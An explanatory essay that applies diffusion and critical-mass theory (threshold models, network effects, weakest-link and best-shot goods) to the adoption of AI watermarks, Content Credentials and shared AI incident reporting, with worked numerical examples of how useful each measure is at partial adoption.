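# Critical mass in the adoption of AI safety measures that need near-universal uptake

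## Why some safety measures depend on what everyone else does

Some AI safety measures protect people as soon as one company adopts them, but others are of little use to anyone until most companies have adopted them. The main examples of the second kind are hidden marks in AI-generated text and images, signed records of where a media file came from, and shared reports of AI failures. The problem is much older than AI, and sociologists and economists developed most of the vocabulary for it while studying seed corn, telephones and bank networks.

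### How new things usually spread

The study of how new ideas and tools spread takes its name from *Diffusion of Innovations*, a 1962 book by the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who grew up on an Iowa farm. Singhal and Law (1997), in *A Research Agenda for Diffusion of Innovations Scholars in the 21st Century*, recount that a neighbour had switched to hybrid seed corn, which stood tall in the drought of 1936 while the older variety on the Rogers farm shrivelled. Rogers wanted to know why some farmers adopted innovations quickly while others, often including his father, waited for years.

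In this literature, an innovation is any idea, practice or object that people perceive as new, and diffusion is its spread through a group of people or organisations over time. The total number of adopters of a successful innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, with a long flat start, a steep middle, and a flat top where few people are left to adopt it. Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopt into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards.

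Adoption spreads mostly through information. Orr (2003), reviewing *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*, explains that people weigh costs against benefits but are unsure of the benefits, and most would rather wait than take a risk. Innovators enjoy the risk. Early adopters watch how the innovators get on, and their decision sways the majority because others trust their judgement. Orr says rapid adoption starts once somewhere between 10 and 25 percent of the group has adopted.

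Rogers also identified five qualities that speed an innovation's adoption: a clear advantage over the old way, a good fit with existing habits and values, simplicity, visible results, and the chance to try it on a small scale first. Hybrid corn was easy to try this way because a farmer could plant it in part of one field and compare it with the rest.

All this assumes that an innovation already works for the first person who adopts it, and that everyone else is only slow to find out. That is true of most innovations. The neighbour's hybrid corn would have survived the drought even if nobody else in Iowa had planted any. Going first can even be the best position, since with most technologies the early adopter gains an edge over competitors, according to the Open University's course *Technology, innovation and management*.

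### The telephone

Rogers, Medina and colleagues (2005), in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Diffusion of Innovations*, point out that a telephone is useless to the first person who owns one, and that a community with only a few owners stays in a stable state of "non-telephony". The first owner might have understood the device perfectly and still had no one to call, so more information would not have helped.

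Among *n* telephone subscribers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so two subscribers have one and ten have 45. An eleventh subscriber adds ten more. That person pays for only one line, but the other ten subscribers each gain someone to call without paying for it. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, built an economic theory on this observation. He found that the same service at the same price can typically settle at more than one number of subscribers, which makes starting a new service a problem in its own right.

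An interactive innovation is one whose value to each adopter depends on how many others use it. The term comes from communications research, where Mahler and Rogers (1999), in *The diffusion of interactive communication innovations and the critical mass*, tested the idea on 392 German banks and 12 telecommunications services. They found that the biggest obstacle to adopting a new service was that too few others had it. This was as true of the most innovative banks as of the rest, which fits poorly with the usual account of diffusion, in which a few venturesome adopters start the process. Mahler and Rogers also cautioned that researchers should establish how much the number of other users matters for each service, rather than assume that it always does, and this applies well beyond banking.

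Critical mass is the level of adoption above which further adoption sustains itself and below which adoption declines. Telephones reach it when enough of the people you might want to call have one that getting your own is worth the money. Below that level, even people who already have telephones may give theirs up. The communications scholar M. Lynne Markus argued in 1987 that interactive media therefore either spread very rapidly or fall into disuse.

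Rogers and colleagues place critical mass near the steepest part of the S-curve, which is at half the population if the curve is symmetrical. That is well above the 10 to 25 percent at which Orr says adoption speeds up. Neither figure is a constant that carries over to AI companies.

The last term is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. A household that never pays for a telephone line because it can always use the neighbour's is free-riding in a small way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which people are tempted to free-ride: what each member of a group gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Under these conditions,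 holding back looks like the better choice whether or not the others contribute. Some people may then contribute while others benefit without contributing, or nobody may provide the benefit at all, which is still called a free-rider problem even though nobody gets a free ride.

The telephone mostly avoids the free-rider problem. A household without a line misses nearly all the calls, so the benefit goes largely to those who pay, and once enough people have joined, everyone else wants to join too. Safety measures do not always work this way. If most AI companies marked their output and the public could rely on the marks, a company that marked nothing would still benefit from a better-informed public, and it could also sell to customers who prefer unmarked text. So even after marking passes critical mass, the remaining companies may not adopt it.

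### A filter and a mark

An AI company can filter its own model with a program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks those that would, for example, help someone build a weapon. From the day the company switches the filter on, its model gives out less dangerous help, whatever its competitors do. In this respect the filter is like hybrid corn, which benefits a farmer whether or not the neighbors plant it. Other companies' choices still matter somewhat, because a person turned away by one model can try another, so the public is safer when more companies filter. But each company can reduce the harm its own product does, and can test for itself how well its filter works.

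Suppose that one company marks everything its model writes, and no other company does. A teacher can learn something from finding the mark in an essay, but almost nothing from its absence, because the essay could be the student's own work or the output of any other model. After Anthropic announced plans to mark text written by its Claude models, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that failing to find the mark does not show that a human wrote the passage. A missing mark starts to count as evidence only when coverage, the share of all relevant AI output that a measure reaches, is high, and no company can achieve that alone.

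The company that goes first may also lose customers. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) describes a fear among users that Anthropic's watermark will brand anyone who uses AI. Bergmann thinks this fear rests on a misunderstanding, but customers who have it can still switch to a competitor. A company also can't test the main benefit on a small scale. A trial on one product will show whether the watermark survives editing and whether users mind it, but not how useful the watermark would be if nearly everyone used one.

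### Three measures and the people they need

A watermark here means a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in generated text, images, audio or video so that people can later tell the content came from a machine. A provider is a company that offers an AI model or a product that generates content. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) lists the reasons people want watermarks: curbing spam and scams, suppressing non-consensual pornography, protecting schools and hiring, and keeping AI output out of the data that companies use to train the next models.

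For a watermark to be useful, the provider must embed the signal and someone must run a detector, the tool that checks content for it. Detection is difficult because a developer can build a detector only for its own mark. Without some shared arrangement, Srinivasan notes, a person checking a document has to try the available detectors one at a time and still can't be sure of having tried the right one. So even if every provider used a watermark, readers might benefit little unless they could also use the detectors. Access is already uneven. In October 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it had public tools for identifying images and audio from its models, but that access to its text detection would start with researchers.

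Full coverage is probably out of reach. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it where the developer has no control over its output, and a determined person can degrade a watermark. Srinivasan expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high, but considers it realistic to identify most of the content that comes from popular models. "Near-universal" adoption has to mean something like that, rather than catching every forgery.

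Content Credentials are signed metadata, a record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how people edited it. They follow a common standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the digital signature lets software detect whether someone has altered the record. Watermarks help people identify machine-made content, but credentials can also help photographers show that a picture came from a camera.

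Signed metadata helps readers only if several groups of people do their part. Someone has to build signing into a camera, an editing program or an image generator, and someone has to use it. A platform, such as a social network, has to keep the metadata when it processes the file. Readers then have to see the record and know what it means. If a platform removes the metadata on upload, the signing doesn't help that platform's readers. Adoption by camera makers alone, or by platforms alone, therefore achieves very little.

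European law now puts pressure on parts of both chains. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated content machine-identifiable and those who publish certain kinds of it, including deepfakes, to label it. The European Commission's voluntary code, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical steps. Providers that sign it commit to marking their output and making the marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Platforms face weaker pressure. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Transparency of AI-generated content* that the code only encourages them to preserve metadata, and doubts that marks will survive from end to end in such a fragmented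 online world.

Unlike the other measures, incident reporting concerns events rather than content. It means sharing accounts of AI failures, misuse or near misses with other companies, an authority or the public, so that everyone can learn from one company's accident. Suppose an AI agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files. The company that runs it will probably fix the fault quietly. If five companies have each had such an accident, they might all fail to realise that it is part of a pattern.

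For incident reporting to reveal a pattern and lead to changes, companies have to report, some body has to collect and interpret the reports, and other companies have to act on the findings. Each company wants to read the others' reports but gains almost nothing from filing its own, because it already knows what happened and may get bad publicity or a lawsuit. Even an incomplete set of reports is useful, though, because one good report can prevent a repeat of one accident. Incident reporting therefore depends less on near-universal uptake than watermarking does when people hope to rely on the absence of a watermark. This difference is a reason to heed Mahler and Rogers's caution and examine each measure separately.

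How does adoption spread from a few companies to nearly all of them, and why does it so often stall? How much good does a measure do at 20 or 60 percent coverage? Which companies gain by holding back? Does someone have to go first at a loss, or can a large provider, a platform or a government change the incentives for everyone else? There are theoretical answers to all these questions, but some conflict. The evidence for testing them comes from laboratory experiments on group behaviour, older technical standards that also needed everyone to adopt them, audits of the marks on images and files, the spread of text watermarks in 2026, and the record of incident reporting so far.

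## Theory: how adoption tips or stalls

In the usual account of diffusion, early adopters influence later ones. In Markus's 1987 theory of telephones, fax machines and other interactive media, later adopters also influence earlier ones. Each person who gets a telephone makes existing telephones more useful, and each person who gives one up makes the rest less useful. Markus calls this two-way influence reciprocal interdependence, and it explains why adoption of such media can take off or collapse.

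### Everyone or no one

Markus's theory centres on universal access, which exists when every member of a community can reach every other member through the medium. It is a public good, meaning that everyone in the community can enjoy it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest, but no member can obtain it alone. The first adopters bear the full burden of adopting a medium that reaches hardly anyone. Fulk, Flanagin and colleagues (1996), in *Connective and Communal Public Goods in Interactive Communication Systems*, point out that they also have to keep putting in effort, because a medium only works if people continue to check and answer their messages. Intermediate levels of adoption are hard to sustain because each person who joins or leaves gives others a reason to do the same.

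The number of adopters needed for universal access depends on the size of the community. According to Grant's *Sharpening the Videoconference Target*, firms mostly bought fax machines in pairs until the 1980s, to connect two particular offices. Each pair of offices was a community of two with universal access. Grant used Markus's theory to advise sellers of videoconferencing equipment, and suggested that a bandwagon could start once a tenth of the organisations in a community had the equipment, but gave no data for that figure. Videoconferencing also does not fit the theory neatly, since by Grant's own account its use had grown fairly steadily since the 1970s, neither taking off nor dying out.

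Fulk and colleagues help to explain such cases. Coworkers who email each other can keep doing so even if the rest of the office never logs in. The all-or-nothing pattern should therefore be strongest where people need to reach the whole community, and weaker where their regular contacts are enough. Anyone who wants to treat a missing watermark as evidence that content isn't AI-generated needs nearly the whole community to use watermarks.

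### Why the start is the hard part

A production function is a curve showing how much of the common benefit exists at each level of adoption, or of contributions more generally. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) showed in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* that the shape of this curve largely determines whether a group gets started. They illustrated this with the example of residents telephoning city hall about a pothole.

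In a middle-class area, the first call might give the hole a 40 percent chance of repair. The second call raises the chance to 70 percent, the third to 80, and the sixth to 90. This production function is decelerating, because each contribution adds less than the one before. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls might raise the chance to only 1 percent and the next 20 to 10 percent. Then city officials start to worry, and another 20 calls raise it to 90 percent. This production function is accelerating, because later contributions add more than earlier ones.

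People in this model contribute if their own contribution is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose that a repaired street is worth $50 to each resident and that a call takes $1 worth of the caller's time. In the middle-class area, the first call is worth $20 to the caller, the second $15, and the fifth $1.50. Residents will probably make about five calls and then stop, which makes the repair likely but not certain. In the poor area, each of the first 20 calls is worth only about 2.5 cents to the caller, so nobody makes one. Calls 41 to 60 would be worth $2 each, but the residents never get that far. If 60 residents each made one call, each would have a 90 percent chance of getting the $50 benefit.

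Because of this start-up problem, Oliver and colleagues expect that a group of similar people with modest means will usually respond to an accelerating production function with "a lot of nothing going on". If contributions do get past the flat part of the curve, each one makes the next more worthwhile and the process snowballs. Contributions are much easier to start when the function is decelerating, although people may then leave the work to whoever contributes first.

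Markus proposed that interactive media have accelerating production functions, which fits the way each new telephone subscriber adds more connections than the last. Watermarks are similar to the extent that people want to treat a missing watermark as evidence that content isn't AI-generated, because the first few companies to adopt watermarks add almost nothing to the reliability of that evidence.

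### A hundred thresholds

The residents in the pothole example all want the repair equally, but members of real groups differ, and small differences can matter a great deal. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes each actor by an adoption threshold, the share of others who must have adopted before that actor will. The paper's main example is a riot, but Granovetter meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of innovations too.

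Imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the only difference between the crowds is that one person's threshold is higher by 1.

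In general, if *r* is the share that has joined, the share after the next round is *F*(*r*), the proportion of people whose thresholds are *r* or lower. Joining stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation (the spread of the curve) was below about 12.2, no more than about six people joined. Just above that value, nearly all did, though the average threshold hadn't changed.

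Low adoption is therefore poor evidence of low interest. If only one AI company marks its text, most of the others might still be willing to do the same once two or three competitors did.

One objection is that people do not apply their thresholds so exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated the bell-curve case at the critical spread again, but let each person occasionally act too early or fail to act, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. Without errors, an average of 25 percent of each group of 100 joined, and the result varied enormously between groups. When errors were allowed, whole groups of 100 joined within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted out of turn and made up for the missing threshold. In large groups, then, a single missing threshold need not stop adoption from spreading.

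### Deriving a critical mass

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. *Network Effects in Markets and Games* (Wolitzky, 2022) sets out a small economic model for products such as social networks. The model derives the thresholds from costs and benefits and shows where the critical mass lies.

Suppose that many actors each decide whether to adopt a measure, and let *n* be the share that adopts. Adoption costs every actor the same amount, *c*, and gives each adopter a benefit of θ*n*, where θ (theta) is how much that actor cares about the measure. The values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the actor who cares most would get a benefit of 1 if everyone adopted. A *c* of 0.16 means that adoption costs 16 percent of that benefit.

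An actor adopts if θ*n* is greater than *c*, which is the same as saying that θ is greater than *c*/*n*. Because the values of θ are evenly spread, the share of actors for whom this is true is 1 − *c*/*n*, or zero if *c* is larger than *n*. Adoption settles where the share that wants to adopt equals the share that has adopted:

*n* = 1 − *c*/*n*

Multiplying both sides by *n* and rearranging gives *n*² − *n* + *c* = 0, and the solutions are

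*n* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*c*)) / 2

If *c* is 0.16, the square root is 0.6, and the two solutions are 0.2 and 0.8. Zero is always a third resting point, because nobody adopts a measure that is worthless without other adopters.

The two solutions behave very differently. Suppose that 21 percent of actors have adopted. At that level 24 percent want to, and once they have adopted, 33 percent want to, then 51, 69 and 77 percent, until adoption settles at 80. If only 19 percent have adopted, then 16 percent find it worthwhile, and after they alone remain, nobody does. So 20 percent is the critical mass and 80 percent is the stable level. Other costs give other pairs:

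| Cost of adopting (*c*) | Critical mass | Stable level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 0.25 | None | 0% |

Lower costs reduce the critical mass and raise the level at which adoption settles. But they don't start adoption by themselves, because when nobody has adopted, the benefit is zero and even a very small cost exceeds it.

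A small rise in cost can also make adoption collapse. At *c* = 0.25, adoption can hold at half of the actors, but any loss of adopters sets off a collapse. At 0.26, no level above zero lasts, even though universal adoption would bring an average benefit of 0.5, nearly twice the cost. Actors who care little about the measure would gain less from it than it costs them, and when they drop out, it becomes worth less to everyone else.

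Even when adoption tips, at a cost of 0.16 a fifth of actors never adopt, because the measure is worth too little to them. Wolitzky shows that everyone in such a model is at least as well off at a higher resting point as at a lower one, so an industry stuck at zero adoption isn't stuck because its members prefer it.

These percentages are not forecasts for watermarks. They depend on the assumptions that the benefit grows in proportion to adoption and that interest is evenly spread, and nobody has measured either for AI companies. The critical mass still depends on the cost and on how much the actors care, so there is no reason to expect a universal figure such as Grant's tenth.

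### What people expect

Actors usually have to decide before they know what the others will do, so the *n* in their calculations is a forecast, and it can be self-fulfilling. With a cost of 0.16, if everyone expects 80 percent to adopt, adoption is worthwhile for 80 percent and they adopt, but if everyone expects nobody to adopt, nobody does. Shy (2010), in *A Short Survey of Network Economics*, finds the same pattern in Rohlfs's model of telephone subscriptions, where the smaller of the two possible networks is unstable and marks the critical mass.

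Expected adoption can therefore have the same effect as actual adoption. Suppose nobody has adopted, but a credible announcement convinces everyone that half soon will. Then 68 percent adopt at once, and adoption climbs towards 80 percent.

High expectations can't sustain adoption of a measure that costs too much, although they can hide the problem for a while. At a cost of 0.26, if everyone initially expects 80 percent adoption, about 68 percent adopt. Once people see that figure, some withdraw, and adoption falls to 61 percent and then to 58. After six rounds it is still just above half, and an observer might conclude that the measure had caught on, but by the fourteenth round it has fallen to zero.

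Chance matters too. In a version of Wolitzky's model where actors arrive one at a time and choose permanently, the preferences of those who happen to arrive first can determine which stable level the group reaches.

A contract can change expectations more reliably. Oliver and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood that needs $100,000 for a lawyer to save its school. Jones will lose $30,000 if the school closes. If he gives $10,000 alone at the start, he raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. If the neighbours instead sign an agreement under which everybody pays an agreed amount or everybody gets their money back, Jones's $10,000 helps to buy a certain victory, worth $30,000 to him. His interests and costs are the same as before, but he no longer has to guess what the neighbours will do. A promise to watermark that took effect only when enough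 competitors had made it would work the same way.

### Reaching everyone and pooling information

Fulk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of public good that communication systems provide. A connective good is the ability to reach everyone else directly, as with the telephone. A communal good is a shared store of information, such as a library or a database, that members can use without contacting each other.

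A few members can pay for the equipment behind a connective good, but they can't use it for everyone else. An organisation can give all its staff email accounts, but the system will still fail if they don't read their messages.

Marks on content mostly follow this pattern. A few large companies could pay for a shared detector or write a common standard, which would be like laying the telephone wires, but they could not mark another company's output. Content Credentials can be useful with fewer participants. A photographer whose readers all use one platform needs that platform to take part and may not care about the rest. Wolitzky calls this a local network effect, where the choices of an actor's own contacts matter more than the overall share of adopters.

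In Wolitzky's model, non-adopters get nothing, so they can't free-ride. If companies that mark nothing do benefit from other companies' marks, high adoption may give them less reason to join than it does in the model.

An incident database is a communal good. Fulk and colleagues discuss a similar one, shared by police agencies that investigate drug cartels. An agency can use information from other agencies' informants while withholding information from its own informants for fear of exposing them. Incident reporting is open to the same kind of free-riding. Rewards for contributing can help, but if they depend on the number of entries, they can also fill the database with junk.

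The number of contributors a communal good needs depends on who holds the information. A dating service needs details that only each subscriber can give, so a small group can't fill it. When a few members hold most of the information, they can supply nearly everything of value. If a handful of providers handle most AI use, they probably also see a large share of the failures, so a useful incident database could start with them. A few providers are not enough for marks on content if people want to draw conclusions from a missing mark.

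Theorists disagree about whether it helps if members are unequal. Oliver and colleagues think it does, because a varied group is more likely to contain someone with enough interest or money to get through the flat part of the curve. Terry Connolly and Brian Thorn, whose work on shared databases Fulk and colleagues review, expected the opposite because they thought people contribute information when they expect others to return the favour, and a company with a lot to report gets little back from one with almost nothing. Connolly and Thorn's experiment and a later survey of electronic bulletin boards supported this view. In incident reporting, a few dominant providers could therefore make the database easier to fill but also have less reason to contribute.

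### A few large companies

All these models work best when there are many small actors. Wolitzky assumes each actor is too small to affect the total, which is reasonable for people choosing a messaging app but not for the companies that make the leading AI models.

Suppose that one provider produces a quarter of all AI-generated text, and let *n* be the share of that text, across all providers, that carries a mark. When this provider adopts, *n* goes from zero to 25 percent in one step. That exceeds the critical mass of 20 percent if the cost is 0.16, but falls well short of the 40 percent needed if the cost is 0.24. Adoption among large providers therefore moves in jumps, so it makes little sense to look for a tipping point on a smooth curve.

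A large company can also take into account how others will respond. In the school example, a developer that owned 50 of the neighbourhood's 1,000 houses and stood to lose $1 million would gain by paying the lawyer's whole $100,000 bill, whatever the other owners did. A big provider may be in a similar position, but whether it would gain by going first depends on its own costs and how its competitors respond.

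Granovetter's problem of the missing threshold is worse in small groups. If five providers will adopt after zero, one, two, three and four others have done so, all five adopt. But if the second provider decides to wait for two others instead of one, only the first adopts. Chance is unlikely to help such a small group much. When Macy and Evtushenko repeated their simulation with groups of ten, the random errors that had helped larger groups made the outcome only slightly more predictable, even after 100 rounds.

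Companies may also pay more attention to some competitors than others. Granovetter describes a person with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 out of 100 have joined. If 15 of their 20 friends are among those 48, and friends count double, the person perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, as having joined, and so joins too. A provider might likewise respond to its two closest rivals while ignoring a dozen smaller companies.

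On the other hand, five companies, unlike a crowd of strangers, can meet, see at once whether a competitor has kept its word, and sign the kind of all-or-nothing agreement that would save Jones's school. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are better at providing public goods partly because everyone notices who has contributed. A regulator can also deal with five companies one by one.

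The many-actor models remain more useful for the parts of each measure that involve many people. Content Credentials depend on many photographers, editors, publishers and readers, each of whom has little effect on the total. Text watermarks depend mainly on a few providers, but anyone who runs an openly released model can decide whether to leave its watermark on, and those decisions are about as scattered as the ones Markus had in mind.

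## Theory: what a measure is worth when only some adopt it

In the model where a fifth of companies formed a critical mass, a measure's benefit grows in proportion to adoption, so adoption by half of all companies brings half the possible benefit. This often isn't true of watermarks, Content Credentials and incident reports. When half of all companies adopt one of these measures, it can bring nearly half of the possible benefit or almost none, depending on what people want to use it for.

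### Three ways to build a wall

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted common goods by how people's contributions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the distinction with a city that needs a wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, it is a total-effort good, and an hour of work counts the same whoever does it. If attackers will climb over the lowest point, the wall is a weakest-link good, because only the height at that point matters. If the builders put up several walls and only the highest matters, they are providing a best-shot good.

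The value of partial adoption depends on which of the three kinds of good a measure provides. In a total-effort good, half the effort brings a good part of the protection. In a weakest-link good, one builder who does nothing cancels everyone else's work. In a best-shot good, a single excellent contribution is enough, and the others add nothing.

Varian shows that adding parties with varying costs makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so, because a larger group is more likely to include both a very good contributor and a very bad one. Suppose each AI provider independently has a 90 percent chance of adopting a watermark. The chance that all of them adopt it is 59 percent with five providers and 12 percent with twenty.

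One advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody can free-ride on someone else's extra effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

Few real measures fit one type exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot goods as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contributions matter most, but larger ones still count. A watermark's type can even depend on the question someone uses it to answer.

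### When the detector finds nothing

An editor wants to know whether an article is AI-made, and a detector finds no mark in it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the editor has learned. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 articles are AI-made, and that the detector catches 90 percent of marked articles and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. At 20 percent coverage, 60 of the 300 AI-made articles carry a mark. The detector catches 54 of these, so 246 AI-made articles come back clean, along with 693 of the 700 human-written ones. AI-made articles are therefore 26 percent of the 939 clean results. A clean result lowers the editor's estimate of the chance that an article is AI-made from 30 percent to 26 percent.

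In general, if *p* is the share of content that is AI-made, *c* the coverage, *d* the detection rate for marked items and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an item with no hit is AI-made is

*p*(1 − *cd*) / [*p*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The same assumptions give these results at other levels of coverage:

| Coverage | Chance that the item is AI-made if the detector finds no mark | Chance that the item is AI-made if the detector finds a mark |
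|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 66% |
| 20% | 26% | 89% |
| 50% | 19% | 95% |
| 90% | 8% | 97% |
| 100% | 4% | 97% |

As coverage rises, the chance that an unmarked item is AI-generated falls slowly at first and then faster. Going from zero to 20 percent coverage lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points, and going from 80 to 100 percent lowers it by nearly 7. This is a mildly accelerating production function.

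It becomes much sharper if the editor needs a set level of confidence before publishing. An editor who will accept a 10 percent risk needs coverage of about 83 percent. One who will accept only 5 percent needs about 98 percent, and one who insists on 3 percent can't reach that level with this detector even if every provider marks everything. For these editors, the first half of adoption changes no decisions, and the missing mark behaves much like a weakest-link good.

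The larger the share of AI-made items in a category, the more coverage people need before they can rely on a missing mark. If 80 percent of the items are AI-made, as might be true of junk product reviews, an item with no hit still has a 43 percent chance of being AI-made at 90 percent coverage.

### Coverage times detection

Coverage and the detection rate appear in the formula only as a product, *cd*. Twenty percent coverage with 90 percent detection gives 0.18. Full coverage with 17 percent detection, a rate testers have measured for edited text, gives 0.17. In both cases an item with no hit has a 26 percent chance of being AI-made. Even if every provider adopted a mark, the editor could therefore be no better off than if a fifth of AI output carried a sturdier one.

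Each provider's contribution to the total is its share of AI text multiplied by its detection rate. A provider that produces 40 percent of AI text, with a 90 percent detection rate, adds 0.36, while one that produces 10 percent, with the same detection rate, adds 0.09. If the large provider's detection rate drops to 60 percent, the total falls by 0.12, which is more than the smaller provider's entire contribution. Persuading a small holdout to adopt a mark may therefore raise the total less than improving a mark that is already widely used.

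Detection rates also depend on what the model is writing. A text watermark nudges the model's choices between acceptable words, so it needs places where several words would do. Srinivasan explains that there are many ways to write a children's story, fewer ways to write correct code, and only one way to reproduce the Declaration of Independence. A provider could therefore watermark all its output and still do very little to help detect AI-written code.

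### When the detector finds a mark

A detected mark is useful at much lower adoption. In the table, it raises the chance that an item is AI-made from 30 to 89 percent at only 20 percent coverage, and further adoption barely increases that chance.

This depends on false alarms being rare compared with real hits. At 1 percent coverage, the detector in the example would flag 0.9 percent of AI-made articles and 1 percent of human-written ones, so a hit would be no evidence that an article was AI-made. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the chance that a flagged article is AI-made to 79 percent.

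Even that rate can be too high when marked items are very rare. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, imagine a platform that screens a million documents, of which 0.1 percent carry a watermark. With a 90 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, the platform gets about 900 correct hits and 999 false ones, so only 47.4 percent of its hits are right. This would matter more to a platform that suspended accounts than to one that only studied its traffic.

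Wider adoption can also make a detected watermark less reliable evidence of AI authorship if each provider has its own detector. Suppose ten providers cover all AI output and someone runs all ten detectors on every article. If each detector has an independent 1 percent false-alarm rate, together they flag nearly 10 percent of human-written articles, and the chance that a flagged article is AI-made falls from 97 to about 80 percent. Under universal adoption, each separate detector must therefore be stricter than if it were used alone. Phan and colleagues raise a similar problem for systems that accept many watermark keys, and recommend testing the false-alarm rate with all the intended keys in use.

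### Counting instead of judging

Partial coverage can be very useful for measuring how much AI content there is, if no verdict on individual items is needed. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. A music service could track the share of AI-made songs in each genre, or a university could estimate how much of its coursework is AI-written without accusing anyone.

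In the running example, at 50 percent coverage, a detector flags 142 of every 1,000 articles, 135 correctly and 7 by mistake. An analyst who knows the coverage, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can calculate the true number of AI-made articles, which is 300. The coverage figure is the weak point. If coverage is really 40 percent but the analyst believes it is 50, the detector flags 115 articles and the analyst estimates 239 AI-made articles instead of 300. If coverage stays roughly constant, the analyst can still see whether AI content is increasing, even though the estimated level is wrong.

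Filtering is similar. With 90 percent detection, a company filtering AI text out of its training data can remove 18 percent of that text at 20 percent coverage and 81 percent at 90 percent coverage. Each extra point of coverage removes the same amount, so filtering is close to a total-effort good.

Susser and colleagues say that watermarks must reach a critical mass of AI content before they can serve as a measure of this kind, but they think persuading a few major providers would be enough. They expect the unmarked output of models that people run themselves to be a trace amount compared with the output of those providers. They do not measure this, and it depends on how many people keep using the big providers' products. Outsiders also need a representative sample of a platform's content, which only the platform may be able to supply.

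### A chain of four links

How many readers Content Credentials inform depends on how often each link in the chain holds. Suppose that 50 percent of files are signed, that 30 percent of signed files keep their record, that platforms display 50 percent of the surviving records, and that readers notice 40 percent of those on display. These rates are again illustrations. The share of files whose credentials inform anyone is

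0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03

or 3 percent, although none of the rates is below 30 percent. Universal signing would raise the result only to 6 percent, while universal preservation would raise it to 10. Even if all four rates were 80 percent, the credentials would inform readers of only 41 percent of files.

This is a weaker-link good in Cornes and Hartley's sense. Improving the worst link by ten percentage points helps most, but improving any other link helps too. If this were a pure weakest-link good, camera makers would achieve nothing by signing more files until platforms stopped losing the records.

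Multiplying the rates assumes that adoption is scattered. Suppose instead that a tenth of all files belong to publishers whose photographers sign everything and whose own sites preserve and display every record. If readers notice 40 percent of these records, the credentials inform them about 4 percent of all files. Scattered adoption informs them about only 3 percent, even though half of all files are signed. Early adopters of Content Credentials can therefore do better by covering every step for some files than by each improving a different step across the whole industry.

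A missing credential is much harder to interpret. Credentials are easy to strip from a file, and Susser and colleagues argue that stripping them will remain useful until people treat a missing credential as suspicious, which requires signing human-made content as well as AI-made content. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made, the other 700 are real photographs, and only the photographs can carry a valid camera credential. If half the photographs are signed and 30 percent of those keep their credential, 105 arrive with one and 595 without. An image without a credential then has a 34 percent chance of being AI-made, barely more than the 30 percent for images in general. If 90 percent of the photographs arrived with a credential, that chance would rise to 81 percent.

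### Two reports of the same accident

An incident database can help prevent repeat accidents and reveal common causes, and low participation hurts the second use much more. A single report that prevents a repeat is a best-shot good, at least for that fault, but recognising a common cause takes at least two similar reports.

Let *r* be the share of incidents that companies report, and suppose they decide independently of each other. The chance that both incidents in a matching pair are reported is then *r*². If companies report 30 percent of incidents, only 9 percent of matching pairs become visible. Doubling the reporting rate to 60 percent quadruples this to 36 percent.

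Common faults are easier to detect. If the same fault has hit five companies and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 83 percent chance of at least one report and a 47 percent chance of at least two. With ten companies, the chance of at least two reports is 85 percent. So a little-used database can still expose widespread problems, but it will miss most rare ones, which may include faults nobody has thought to look for.

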